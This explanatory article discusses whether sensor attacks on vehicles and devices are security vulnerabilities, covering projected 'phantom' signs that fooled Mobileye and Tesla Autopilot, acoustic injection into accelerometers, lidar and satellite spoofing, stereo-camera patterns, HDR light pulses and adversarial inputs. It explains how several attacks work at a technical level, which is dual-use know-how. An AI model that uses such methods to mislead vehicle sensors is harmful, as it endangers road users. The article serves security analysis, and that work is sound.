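# Classifying Perception-Based Sensor Attacks as Security Vulnerabilities

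## What perception-based attacks are and why their status is disputed

A perception-based attack makes a machine measure or interpret its surroundings wrongly, without altering its software or breaking into its network. Cars, aircraft, drones and industrial machines are exposed because they act on sensor data. Signal injection uses sound, light or electromagnetic energy to make a sensor register something that is not there. Spoofing sends a false signal of the kind the sensor is designed to receive, such as a counterfeit satellite signal, while jamming drowns the true signal in noise. An adversarial input is an object or image, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it, whose pattern causes a trained recognition model to misclassify it.

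Security practice developed largely around mistakes in code. Someone finds a mistake, the supplier confirms it, it gets a number in a public catalogue, and a patch removes it. Perception-based attacks fit this routine badly because the code may be doing exactly what its programmers intended. Researchers and manufacturers have therefore disagreed about whether such attacks reveal security vulnerabilities. One of the better documented disputes began in 2019 and concerns "phantoms", projected or displayed images that a car's driver-assistance system treats as real objects.

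### The phantom experiments

Ben Nassi, then a doctoral student at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, and his colleagues tested two commercial products. The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on camera that sits behind the windscreen and warns the driver through a small display, but cannot steer or brake. The second product was Autopilot, the Tesla Model X's driver-assistance package, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision.

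The Mobileye work came first. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues drove a Renault Captur fitted with a Mobileye 630 towards a screen at about 25 km/h. A projector threw speed-limit signs onto the screen, and they varied one property of the sign at a time. Colour made no difference, and the device accepted even a black-and-white sign. It rejected all seven altered shapes, from a triangle to a star. It accepted signs with altered numbers, showing 70 for a sign that read 71 and 110 for one that read 190. It recognised a sign projected for only 100 milliseconds. In the final test, a drone with a projector cast a 90 km/h sign onto a building in a street with a 30 km/h limit, and the display in the passing car changed to 90.

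In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended the work to two generations of Tesla hardware. The car braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. In another test, it followed projected lane markings across the yellow line towards the oncoming lane. Both results appear in Paganini's *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a reprint of the group's web page.

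In the billboard test reported in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames (500 milliseconds in total) of a McDonald's advertisement. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television on a campus road, in place of a roadside billboard. The Tesla approached with Autopilot engaged and stopped in the middle of the road. It relied on the camera even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had no solid sign to detect.

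The project page of Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, gives a shorter time of 125 milliseconds for the sign that stopped the Tesla. The 500 milliseconds in the published demonstration is the more reliable figure. Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, the university security centre's repost of an October 2020 Wired article, reports that 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and gives an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye. The project page's figure for the Tesla is therefore probably the Mobileye figure.

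These demonstrations took place on closed or quiet roads and did little harm. The Mobileye only displayed a wrong number, and the Tesla slowed by four miles per hour for the phantom pedestrian. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU, said the Tesla had mostly responded "pretty reasonably" to deliberate attempts to confuse it. Similar attacks also work without a projector. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers hid a speed-limit sign in a printed lottery advertisement, stuck it to the back of a car, and got a Mobileye 630 PRO in the car behind to read it as a genuine sign. *PHANTOM* (2025) used visual illusions to make recognition models misclassify objects in a driving simulator, in sun, cloud and rain and at speeds of 20 to 50 miles per hour.

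### What the researchers and the companies said

Nassi and colleagues wrote on their project page that phantoms are "definitely not bugs". They said that phantoms do not result from poor coding and that no programmer can patch them by adding an "if" statement. Instead, phantoms reflect "a fundamental flaw" in recognition models that were not trained to tell real objects from fake ones. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*, a press report from February 2020, paraphrased this as a statement that phantom attacks are not security vulnerabilities. The paraphrase goes further than the project page, where the researchers deny only that phantoms are bugs. They had also taken their findings to the two companies' bug-bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security problems.

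Mobileye's response is known only second-hand. A journalist sat in on a conference call with senior executives and described it in Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, which was out by 6 July 2019, when Boing Boing's *Autonomous vehicles fooled by drones that project too-quick-for-humans road-signs* (2019) linked to it. In the journalist's summary, the company insisted that there was no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw and nothing of interest, and that the system had found an image of a street sign, which was good enough. Threatpost later printed almost the same sentence as a direct quotation, which the researchers said came from Mobileye. The wording is so close that the quotation very likely comes from the journalist's summary. Mobileye was talking about a false speed limit on a device that only gives warnings, months before the Tesla results came out.

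The executives wanted to reserve the word "spoofing" for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack, which excludes a sign on a wall. They also argued that the same quality of image recognition would be good enough for semi-autonomous cars, because other inputs, such as satellite positioning, would contradict a false sign. The journalist accepted the definition for the sake of argument but was not persuaded, because the camera had still accepted a sign as legitimate when no human driver would have.

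Tesla's two replies on record both reached the press through the researchers. In the first, printed by Threatpost, Tesla declined to comment on behaviour "after doing manual modifications to the internal configuration" of the vehicle. The researchers, who had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature for one demonstration, answered that this had no influence on the braking or the lane-crossing. In the second, an October 2020 email quoted by Wired, Tesla described Autopilot as "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver". Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, objected that people do not use it that way. Threatpost also reported that "vendors" had said there was no actual vulnerability, but the only supporting words it gave were ones it attributed to Mobileye. Tesla did not say in either reply whether it considered the attacks evidence of a vulnerability.

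Charlie Miller, an outside expert then in charge of autonomous-vehicle security architecture at the driverless-car company Cruise, was sceptical for a different reason. He told Wired that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would not have been fooled by a picture on a billboard. In the same article, Nassi said relying on such cross-checks has a drawback, because a car that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will "probably have some accidents". The group suspected that Tesla had chosen to brake when in doubt, as "better safe than sorry". Miller countered that this problem had already been solved in fully autonomous cars with lidar, and that the attack was not a serious one against the systems he knew.

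Many of these claims can be true together. The code can be free of mistakes, the driver can be responsible for watching the road, and different sensors might have detected the trick, yet a stranger with a cheap projector can still make the car brake. The parties disagreed less about what had happened than about which of these facts should determine how to classify it.

### From light to brakes

The sensing chain is the path from a physical signal to an action. When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign passes through a lens onto a chip, where each light-sensitive cell builds up an electric charge. Electronics amplify the charge, and a converter turns it into numbers. Software cleans up the resulting image, and a recognition model labels a region of it "stop sign" with some degree of confidence. Fusion combines that result with measurements from radar, lidar or ultrasonic sensors.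 Planning software then decides to stop, and the control system applies the brakes. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe much the same sequence but place fusion before recognition in designs that combine raw sensor data, and real cars differ in which order they use.

Information goes missing at the very start of the chain. A simple camera forms an image whose height is proportional to the object's height divided by its distance:

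image height = focal length × object height ÷ distance

A sign of normal size at 20 metres and a sign twice as tall at 40 metres produce images of the same height. The software can't tell them apart from a single picture alone, so it has to infer distance using assumptions, for instance about how big signs usually are. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that exploits this by placing an extra lens in front of the car's camera. The lens changes the apparent size of objects, and so changes the distance that the software infers.

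Attackers can also exploit the timing of a sensor's measurements. Many camera chips expose the rows of an image one after another, so light that flickers fast enough leaves coloured stripes across the picture. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack that uses these stripes to disrupt traffic sign recognition. The picture is wrong even though each row accurately recorded the light that reached it. Other sensors rely on different assumptions. Lidar depends on the pulse it times being an echo of its own, and satellite positioning depends on the signals coming from satellites.

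Training adds another gap to recognition. A model learns to recognize stop signs from many labelled pictures. If none of those pictures shows a projection labelled "fake", the model has not been trained to tell projections from real signs. An engineer could compare every line of the program with its specification and find no error, because the program was specified to detect things that look like stop signs.

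Some error will thus remain in any sensing system, however carefully its makers build it. This is the manufacturers' strongest point, but it does not show that any particular error is unavoidable. For example, a stop sign in the corner of an advertisement is in an odd place and lacks depth, and the researchers who studied phantom attacks built a detector that uses clues of this kind.

### The words in the dispute

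The dispute arises partly because people often use "bug", "flaw" and "vulnerability" interchangeably, while software engineers distinguish between them. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws*, an article about a 2014 initiative of the IEEE Computer Society, divides defects into implementation bugs and design flaws. A bug is a mistake in carrying out a design, such as a wrong comparison or a missing check. A design flaw is a mistake in the design itself, so even perfect code would reproduce it. Design flaws are more fundamental and cost more to change, according to SANS's *Different ways of looking at security bugs*, which draws on the software-security author Gary McGraw. By these definitions, the phantom researchers were consistent when they wrote "not bugs" and "fundamental flaw" in the same answer.

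*Weakness*, a glossary entry from NIST, the United States standards institute, includes a definition from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. It defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior". Because a characteristic counts, a product can have a weakness even if nobody made a mistake. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to violate a security policy, though official wordings differ, and NIST alone lists several. The security policy is the rule about what an outsider must not be able to make the product do. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, from the non-profit organisation that maintains much of this vocabulary, notes that this policy is generally implicit in the code or in the programmers' assumptions. For example, few car makers will have written down that a stranger must not be able to stop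 their car with a television, but most buyers would take it for granted.

An exploit is the means by which someone takes advantage of a vulnerability. If the Tesla had one, the doctored advertisement was the exploit.

The remaining terms come from record-keeping. A CVE identifier is the public number for one vulnerability in one or more products, issued under the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. A numbering authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign these identifiers, and many CNAs are suppliers that number the vulnerabilities in their own products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of weakness. A specific case in a specific product gets a CVE identifier instead, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula that rates the severity of a vulnerability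 from 0 to 10.

A fix removes the vulnerability, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel is at best a mitigation.

### What depends on the label

The label determines who hears about the problem and who rules on it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a request for an identifier went first to the numbering authority whose scope fitted best, often the product's supplier. That supplier then had the first say on whether its own product was vulnerable. But if the flaw was already public and the authority declined or did not respond within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme had to decide. The programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) replaced these rules and have been in force since 25 August.

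The label also determines whether an attack has a public record. Under the 2024 rules, numbering authorities were to assign identifiers whether or not a fix was available, so an attack that nobody knows how to stop could still have an entry that fleet operators, insurers and other researchers can look up. Without an entry, they depend on conference papers and press reports, and in the phantom case a paraphrase turned into a quotation within a few months.

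Legal duties also depend on whether a problem counts as a vulnerability. Cybersecurity rules require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities and in some cases to report them, whereas a car that simply perceives too poorly falls under vehicle-safety law, which has its own tests, authorities and recalls. A problem that fits neither description may leave nobody with a clear duty to act.

Cost is another reason for the dispute. A supplier who accepts that a product has a vulnerability will find it hard to refuse a remedy, and here the remedy may mean retraining a model or adding a sensor, which is far more expensive than correcting a line of code. If the behaviour counts as a known limit of a driver aid, the driver becomes responsible for watching for it. Tesla seems to lean toward this view in its second reply.

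Anyone classifying such an attack therefore has to find where in the sensing chain the false information enters or goes unchecked, and then show that the error reaches the brakes or steering. Only then is it useful to test the case against the definitions of a vulnerability, and to ask whether it is instead a safety shortcoming that would appear without an attacker. If it qualifies as a vulnerability, someone must record and score it, disclose it even though a fix may not exist, decide whether the component's supplier or the company that built it into the machine has to act, and check that the remedy works. In practice the steps overlap. Tesla and Mobileye, for example, were receiving emails about phantoms from May 2019, long before anyone had agreed on how to classify them.

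## Finding where in the sensing chain the flaw lies

The component that visibly fails and the component with the flaw often come from different companies. When a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the brakes and the planning software that applied them have both worked correctly. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) explain that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct, so an error in perception leads to a wrong plan and then a dangerous manoeuvre.

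An investigator therefore starts at the brakes and works backwards, comparing the data at each stage with what was in front of the sensor, to find the earliest stage at which the two disagree. This is often hard because commercial sensors rarely expose their intermediate data. When they don't, researchers have to treat the device as a black box and vary the attack one property at a time, as Nassi and colleagues did with their projected signs.

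The investigator needs to identify both the flawed stage and what its designer assumed, then determine whether an outsider can make that assumption false. Outsiders have repeatedly done this with assumptions about the physics of the sensor, the signals it receives, the processing that turns measurements into an image or a distance, and the trained model that interprets the result.

### Sound and the accelerometer

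An accelerometer measures changes in speed and, because gravity also acts on it, tilt. Phones, fitness trackers, pacemakers, drones and cars all contain them. The common type is a microelectromechanical (MEMS) chip with a tiny mass held by springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch. The chip measures this displacement electrically and works out the acceleration:

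acceleration = spring stiffness × displacement ÷ mass

The designer has assumed that only acceleration moves the mass. But sound is a pressure wave, and it pushes on the mass as well. Most sounds move it too little to matter. Any mass on a spring, however, has a resonant frequency at which small pushes arrive in step with its own swing and add up. A tone at that frequency can move the mass a long way, and the chip reports the sum of the two movements:

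measured signal = true acceleration + false acceleration from the sound

In 2017, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues confirmed this in *WALNUT* by shaking a chip 70 times a second while playing a tone at its resonant frequency. The chip's output was the sum of the two signals.

This alone should not be enough for an attack, because the chip's electronics are supposed to remove the tone. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a low-pass filter blocks fast vibrations, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals to produce numbers. Trippel and colleagues found that the amplifier and the filter could each fail in different ways.

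The filter is meant to prevent aliasing, in which a fast vibration looks like a slow one because the converter samples it too rarely. Suppose the converter takes 1,000 samples a second and a 2,001 Hz tone gets through the filter. The tone completes 2.001 cycles between samples, so each sample falls a thousandth of a cycle further along the wave. Over one second, the samples trace a single cycle, exactly as they would for a real 1 Hz movement. At exactly 2,000 Hz, every sample falls at the same point on the wave, so the false reading is constant. Software cannot undo this from the samples alone, because a real movement would have produced the same ones.

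A filter that blocked everything above 500 Hz, half the sampling rate, would have stopped both tones. But real filters don't cut off sharply, and some designers had set the cutoff too close to the chip's resonant frequency or above it. Trippel and colleagues call such a filter an insecure filter.

The amplifier overloads when a signal is too large for it, and cuts off the peaks. If it cuts more from one side of the wave than the other, the average of the signal is no longer zero. The filter then correctly removes the tone and passes on the shifted average, which produces a false steady reading of acceleration.

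A reading that fluctuates under a steady tone points to a flaw in the filter, while one that shifts and stays there points to the amplifier. The researchers used this to diagnose 20 models of accelerometer from five makers, testing two chips of each. They played tones between 2 and 30 kHz from a speaker 10 cm away, at about 110 decibels, and counted any deviation of at least a tenth of normal gravity. In 15 models (75%) the reading fluctuated, which left them open to what the researchers call output biasing, in which an attacker can hold and shape the false reading for a second or two, or for tens of seconds if the converter's timing is very regular. In 13 models (65%) the reading shifted, which left them open to output control, in which the attacker can dictate the false reading for as long as the sound lasts. To demonstrate this, the researchers made the recorded acceleration trace out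 the word "WALNUT".

The researchers also attacked finished products. A Fitbit registered 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes without moving, and a music file played on a phone's own speaker took over an app that steers a toy car when the user tilts the phone. These targets are harmless, and 110 decibels at 10 cm favours an attacker. Casings can also weaken the effect. The same model of chip gave a false reading of up to 2 g (twice normal gravity) inside one Samsung phone and only 0.4 g inside another.

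The results point fairly clearly to the chip makers. Both chips of each model behaved identically, which rules out a manufacturing fault in a single chip. All 15 models from Bosch, STMicroelectronics, InvenSense and Analog Devices were open to output biasing, and none of the five from Murata was. Three of the Murata models, all sold for cars, showed no effect, and the other two gave false readings of only 0.13 and 0.15 g. The unaffected chips were mostly larger, so resistance may require a larger chip. Still, some accelerometers on the market didn't have the problem, which is evidence against any maker's claim that physics makes it unavoidable.

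The chips could also have used a better filter. Most took fewer than 1,500 samples a second, so they could only measure vibrations below 750 Hz correctly, and most resonated above 2,500 Hz. A filter that cut off between those frequencies would have removed little useful signal, though Trippel and colleagues acknowledge that a sharper filter needs more parts and that a stiffer spring makes the sensor less sensitive.

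The company that builds the chip into a product can change less. If its software controls when the converter takes samples, the company can defeat output biasing by varying the timing. This doesn't defeat output control, because the false acceleration is in the signal before the converter samples it. The researchers notified the makers through ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, which issued an alert.

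### Lidar pulses and satellite signals

In the accelerometer, the sensor's own parts distort the measurement. A lidar under attack can work perfectly. It fires a laser pulse, waits for the echo and calculates the distance from the delay:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a false delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 15 metres. The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to build a cloud of points that shows the shapes around it.

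The designer assumes that a pulse of the right wavelength, arriving while the lidar is receiving, is an echo of the lidar's own pulse. An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can send pulses that *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes as indistinguishable from legitimate ones. The lidar times the false pulse accurately and errs only in treating it as an echo.

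The attacker chooses where the false point appears by timing the pulse. An attacker 30 metres away receives the lidar's pulse after 100 nanoseconds, and a reply takes another 100 nanoseconds to return, so an immediate reply produces a point at 30 metres. To place a point closer, the attacker must send a pulse before the lidar's own arrives, which is possible only if the lidar fires on a predictable schedule. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) relied on such a schedule, using equipment that detected one pulse from a Velodyne VLP-16, a widely used lidar, and timed its own pulses to the firings that followed.

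The attacks have become much stronger. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), researchers could reliably inject at most 200 false points into the same model of lidar. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing defences, puts the current limit at 4,200 points in any shape the attacker chooses.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or send them in recognisable patterns, known as fingerprints. Makers originally added these features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from disturbing each other, so they knew that foreign pulses could arrive but designed for accidental ones. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, reports that the features make it harder to inject a chosen shape. They do less to stop an attacker from making a real object disappear. The attacker can send pulses much faster than the lidar does, without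 matching its schedule, so that nearly every measurement contains several false returns and the true echo is lost among them. Under the definitions used here, this is closer to jamming than to spoofing. *ATLAS* describes a refined version that fires only while the lidar is scanning the target, so that only the target disappears from the scene.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) reports that most commercial lidars remain open to attacks of this kind, and that attackers who adapt can defeat a fingerprint based only on timing. The paper's prototype chip also varies the strength of its pulses, but even so it protected only 73% of the points. The lidar maker controls this component, and a car company that buys the lidar can do little about how it recognises its own echoes.

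Satellite navigation rests on a similar assumption, but the receiver sends nothing. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit, the time and a repeating code. The receiver uses the code to work out how long the signal took to arrive, and so how far away the satellite is. The signal travels only one way, so 100 nanoseconds of false delay adds 30 metres to the distance from that satellite. If a forger delays the signals from all satellites equally, only the receiver's clock will be wrong, because the receiver calculates its clock error along with its position. To falsify the position, the forger has to delay the signals from different satellites by different amounts.

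That is possible because the traditional civilian signals carry no proof of origin. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that neither the message nor the code is encrypted, so an attacker can forge the message, shift the code and make the receiver compute an arbitrary position and time. The attacker also needs little power, because the satellites orbit at around 20,000 km and their signals are weak when they arrive. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) gives this weakness as the reason both jamming and spoofing work. A jammed receiver loses its position and the vehicle can switch to another method of navigation, but a spoofed receiver carries on with a wrong position and nothing prompts the vehicle to switch. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (2026) reports that spoofing now disrupts aircraft and ships near conflict zones every day.

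Responsibility is harder to assign for satellite navigation than for lidar. A receiver that follows the published signal specification will accept forgeries. That specification comes from the satellites' operator, which is the United States government for GPS and the European Union for Galileo. Galileo has begun to change its signals. One service lets receivers check that the message is genuine, but an attacker can pass this check by recording real signals and rebroadcasting them later, since their message is authentic. A newer service also encrypts the code, but in September 2026 only two satellites transmitted it, with at most one visible at a time, and a receiver needs four to calculate its position. Receiver makers also have work to do. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) notes that the vast majority of receivers do not yet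 support authentication.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates depth by comparing two pictures taken side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. The difference, measured in pixels, is the disparity:

depth = focal length × baseline ÷ disparity

The baseline is the distance between the two lenses. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 metres, a disparity of 8.4 pixels gives a depth of 10 metres, and a disparity of 4.2 pixels gives a depth of 20 metres.

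To find the disparity, the software takes a small region of the left picture and looks for the region in the right picture that resembles it most. The designer has assumed that there is one best match, but identical stripes break this assumption because each stripe matches its neighbours. *DepthVanish* (2025) puts this in mathematical terms: if the pattern repeats every s pixels, a match at disparity d has about the same matching score as one at d + s, d + 2s and so on. Suppose the stripes in the example above are 4.2 pixels apart and the true disparity is 8.4 pixels. A match that is off by one stripe gives either 4.2 pixels, which doubles the depth to 20 metres, or 12.6 pixels, which cuts it by a third to 6.7 metres.

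Engineers have long known about this ambiguity, but it was less clear whether an attacker could control it. *DepthVanish* reports that simply repeating a pattern inside a patch did not work, as the software still estimated 7.1 metres for an object at 7 metres. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) did achieve fine control with simple repeating patterns. They trace it to the way stereo cameras sample the scene into pixels and to the calibration that lines up the two pictures. Small differences introduced at these steps can favour a wrong match over the right one. Repetition alone is therefore not enough, and the spacing of the pattern in the image presumably matters a great deal.

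The researchers tested two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an attacker could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found a similar weakness in two widely used matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a system that combines stereo with lidar. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack could trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework, and in simulation the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), an account from the lead researcher's university, the University of Florida, adds that the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was.

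The same fault in products from different makers suggests that the flaw lies in the matching method they share. The flaw is in the camera maker's product if the stereo camera calculates depth itself, and in the car company's product if the camera only supplies pictures and the car company runs its own matching software. An investigator has to check which is the case, because the same camera can be used either way.

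*DoubleStar* (2021), an older paper on stereo cameras, shows that the attack does not require a pattern. Two strong beams of light led the software to match two different bright spots as if they were one object, which created an obstacle that did not exist. A person would not confuse the two lights, but the software had no representation of objects to check the match against.

### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

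A single exposure can't capture both a dark road and bright headlights. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture. The short exposures preserve detail in the bright areas and the long ones in the dark areas. This works as long as the light stays about the same from the first exposure to the last.

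In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with a flashing light. In one sensor design they cite, the long exposure lasts a thousand times as long as the short one (43 milliseconds versus 0.043), so a flash will often fall within the long exposure and miss the short one. The camera then merges a picture lit by the flash with one that is not, and the result can be too bright, too dark or washed out. The attacker does not need to touch the camera, know how it merges the pictures or match its timing exactly.

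Any bright light shone into a camera might spoil the picture, so Domeke and colleagues compared their attack with a steady light of equal brightness and with flashes at random frequencies. The clearest result came from a Wyze home security camera. On their brightness scale, the unlit scene measured 11.2. The steady light raised this to 68.2 and the random flashes to 81.5, but the attack darkened the picture to 9.0. In all ten trials of the attack, the camera then switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in poor visibility. It never did so with the steady light or the random flashes.

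The results from other cameras were less clear. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than with the steady light, but only a quarter were that much darker than with random flashes. Several cameras produced brighter pictures. One camera that was not using HDR also reacted: between 27% and 30% of its frames lost at least half their brightness, although very few went almost black. The evidence that merging exposures is the weak point is therefore strong for the Wyze camera but weaker for the group as a whole. The makers do not reveal how their cameras merge exposures, so outsiders cannot check this directly.

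The researchers also tried the attack on a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. With the light three metres in front of the camera, the image area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when something was in the way, but during the attack it showed neither. The researchers do not claim to know why. Because the car was parked, they could not test whether the brakes or steering would have responded. In simulation, the effect weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres and almost disappeared in daylight.

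In an HDR attack, the responsible company is probably the image processor's supplier, which may not be the company whose name is on the camera. Thermal cameras, which detect heat instead of visible light, have comparable problems. heise online's *Study*, a 2026 news report, describes three previously unknown vulnerabilities in thermal cameras' image processing that an attacker could use to create phantom obstacles without physical access.

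### Trained models and adversarial inputs

A system can fail at recognition even when all the data up to that point is accurate. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers placed a specially shaped object on the roof of a car. They sent no false laser pulses, but the lidar system failed to detect the car in 80% of attempts because the recognition model did not identify the unusual shape as a car.

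This is an adversarial input. People still see a car, and only the model is wrong. Nassi and colleagues' phantoms, by contrast, look like real signs to both people and the model.

Simple arithmetic explains a good part of it. Imagine a very basic model that decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. The picture has 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now change every pixel by a single step on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the total typically moves by about 1. If someone who knows the weights makes each change in the direction that lowers the total, the changes all add up:

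10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100

The deliberate change has a hundred times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real recognition models have many layers of such sums, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way.

Training does not remove this sensitivity, because training pictures contain ordinary noise but hardly any deliberate changes. A model can score very well on both the training pictures and the test pictures its developers hold back, and still be easy to mislead. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from this arithmetic and how much comes from models relying on patterns that people ignore, which are real but fragile, in the training pictures.

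An attacker on the road has to change part of the scene rather than individual pixels, so they alter a small area strongly and design the pattern to work from many angles and distances. Gupta and Passerone collect examples: stop signs that a detector consistently misidentified as other objects, a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car, and marks resembling dirt on the road that made a lane-centring system steer left. In one case, instead of printing a pattern, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a model classified it as an 80 km/h sign.

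The attacker does not always need to know the weights either, because some methods use only the model's final answers. Gupta and Passerone also describe a single object that misled seven different lidar recognition models, so a car company can't assume that buying someone else's model would solve the problem.

None of this requires a coding error. The program multiplies and adds correctly, and its behaviour comes from the weights, which no programmer wrote. The weights result from the training pictures and the goal the developers set. The component belongs to whoever trained the model, which may be a supplier such as Mobileye or the car company itself.

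Some attacks depend on flaws at more than one point in the sensing chain. In 2019, researchers injected false lidar points to attack Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Replaying pulses without regard to the recognition software had limited effect, so they calculated which arrangements of false points the software would report as an obstacle. An investigator should record two flaws in such a case, one in the lidar that accepts foreign pulses and one in the model that mistakes a small cluster of points for a vehicle. The lidar maker and the model's developer could each stop the attack, and each has a reason to blame the other.

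### Comparing the entry points

A code review would miss most of these flaws. The accelerometer's flaw is in a circuit, the satellite receiver follows its specification, and the model's behaviour is in its weights. The flaws in stereo matching and HDR merging are closest to ordinary software flaws. A reviewer who asked what happens when two matches score equally well, or when two exposures disagree, could notice that a check is missing. They would be reviewing the design as much as the code, but they could at least identify a specific line of code.

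| Entry point | Broken assumption | Could code review find it? | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer: sound at its resonant frequency | Only acceleration moves the mass, and the electronics remove fast vibrations | No. The flaw is in the filter or amplifier | The chip maker. The device maker can reduce output biasing if its software controls the sampling |
| Lidar: false laser pulses | A pulse of the right wavelength at the right time is the lidar's own echo | Unlikely, as the timing is accurate. A design review could | The lidar maker |
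| Satellite navigation: forged or replayed signals | A correctly formatted signal comes directly from a satellite | No, if the receiver follows the specification | The satellite operator, then the receiver maker |
| Stereo camera: repeating patterns | Each region has one best match in the other picture | Possibly, if the reviewer asks about equally good matches | Whoever supplies the matching software: the camera maker or the car company |
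| HDR camera: pulsed light | The light stays the same between exposures | Possibly, but only the supplier can see the code | The supplier of the image processor |
| Trained model: adversarial inputs | Good results on ordinary pictures carry over to pictures made to mislead | No. The flaw is in the weights | Whoever trained the model |

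## Showing that the whole machine is affected

Misleading a sensor does not always mislead the car. In the 2019 attack on Apollo, replayed laser pulses added false points to the lidar's data but never made the software detect an obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* explains that a real car about seven metres ahead returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than the attackers could inject.

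Even when an attack causes a recognition error, later stages can keep the error from affecting what the machine does. Tracking software follows objects from frame to frame and ignores short gaps in detection. Another sensor may contradict the false reading, or the planning rules may not react because the object is too far away. A driver may notice and take over. To show that an attack endangers the whole machine, a researcher has to show that the error gets past whichever of these safeguards the machine has.

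### How a tracker absorbs missed detections

A recognition model usually examines each frame separately, so it may find a stop sign in one frame and miss it in the next. After a few detections, the tracker creates a record of the sign, called a track. The tracker estimates where the sign should appear next and keeps the track for a while even if the model finds nothing there.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An attack makes the model miss a stop sign in 90% of frames, and the tracker drops a sign only after 10 consecutive misses. If every frame were independent of the others, the chance of missing the sign in 10 given frames would be:

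0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An attack that works in 90% of frames would have only a 35% chance of removing the sign within 10 frames. Over 20 frames, the chance of 10 misses in a row would be about 70%.

Frames are not independent. At 50 km/h, a car whose camera takes 20 pictures a second moves about 70 centimetres between pictures. Neighbouring frames show the sign from almost the same distance and angle and in the same light, so a model that misses it once will probably miss it again. The average miss rate is a poor measure of how long these runs of misses last. A model that misses the sign in 90 of 100 frames might detect it in every tenth frame, in which case the tracker never drops the sign, or only in the first 10, in which case the tracker does drop it.

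Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks on detection alone needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, which no existing attack could achieve. They then attacked the tracker by shifting an object's detected position for a few frames, so that the tracker followed a false path. This worked nearly 100% of the time with an average of three attacked frames, compared with at most 25% for attacks on detection alone.

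### Tests of complete driving systems

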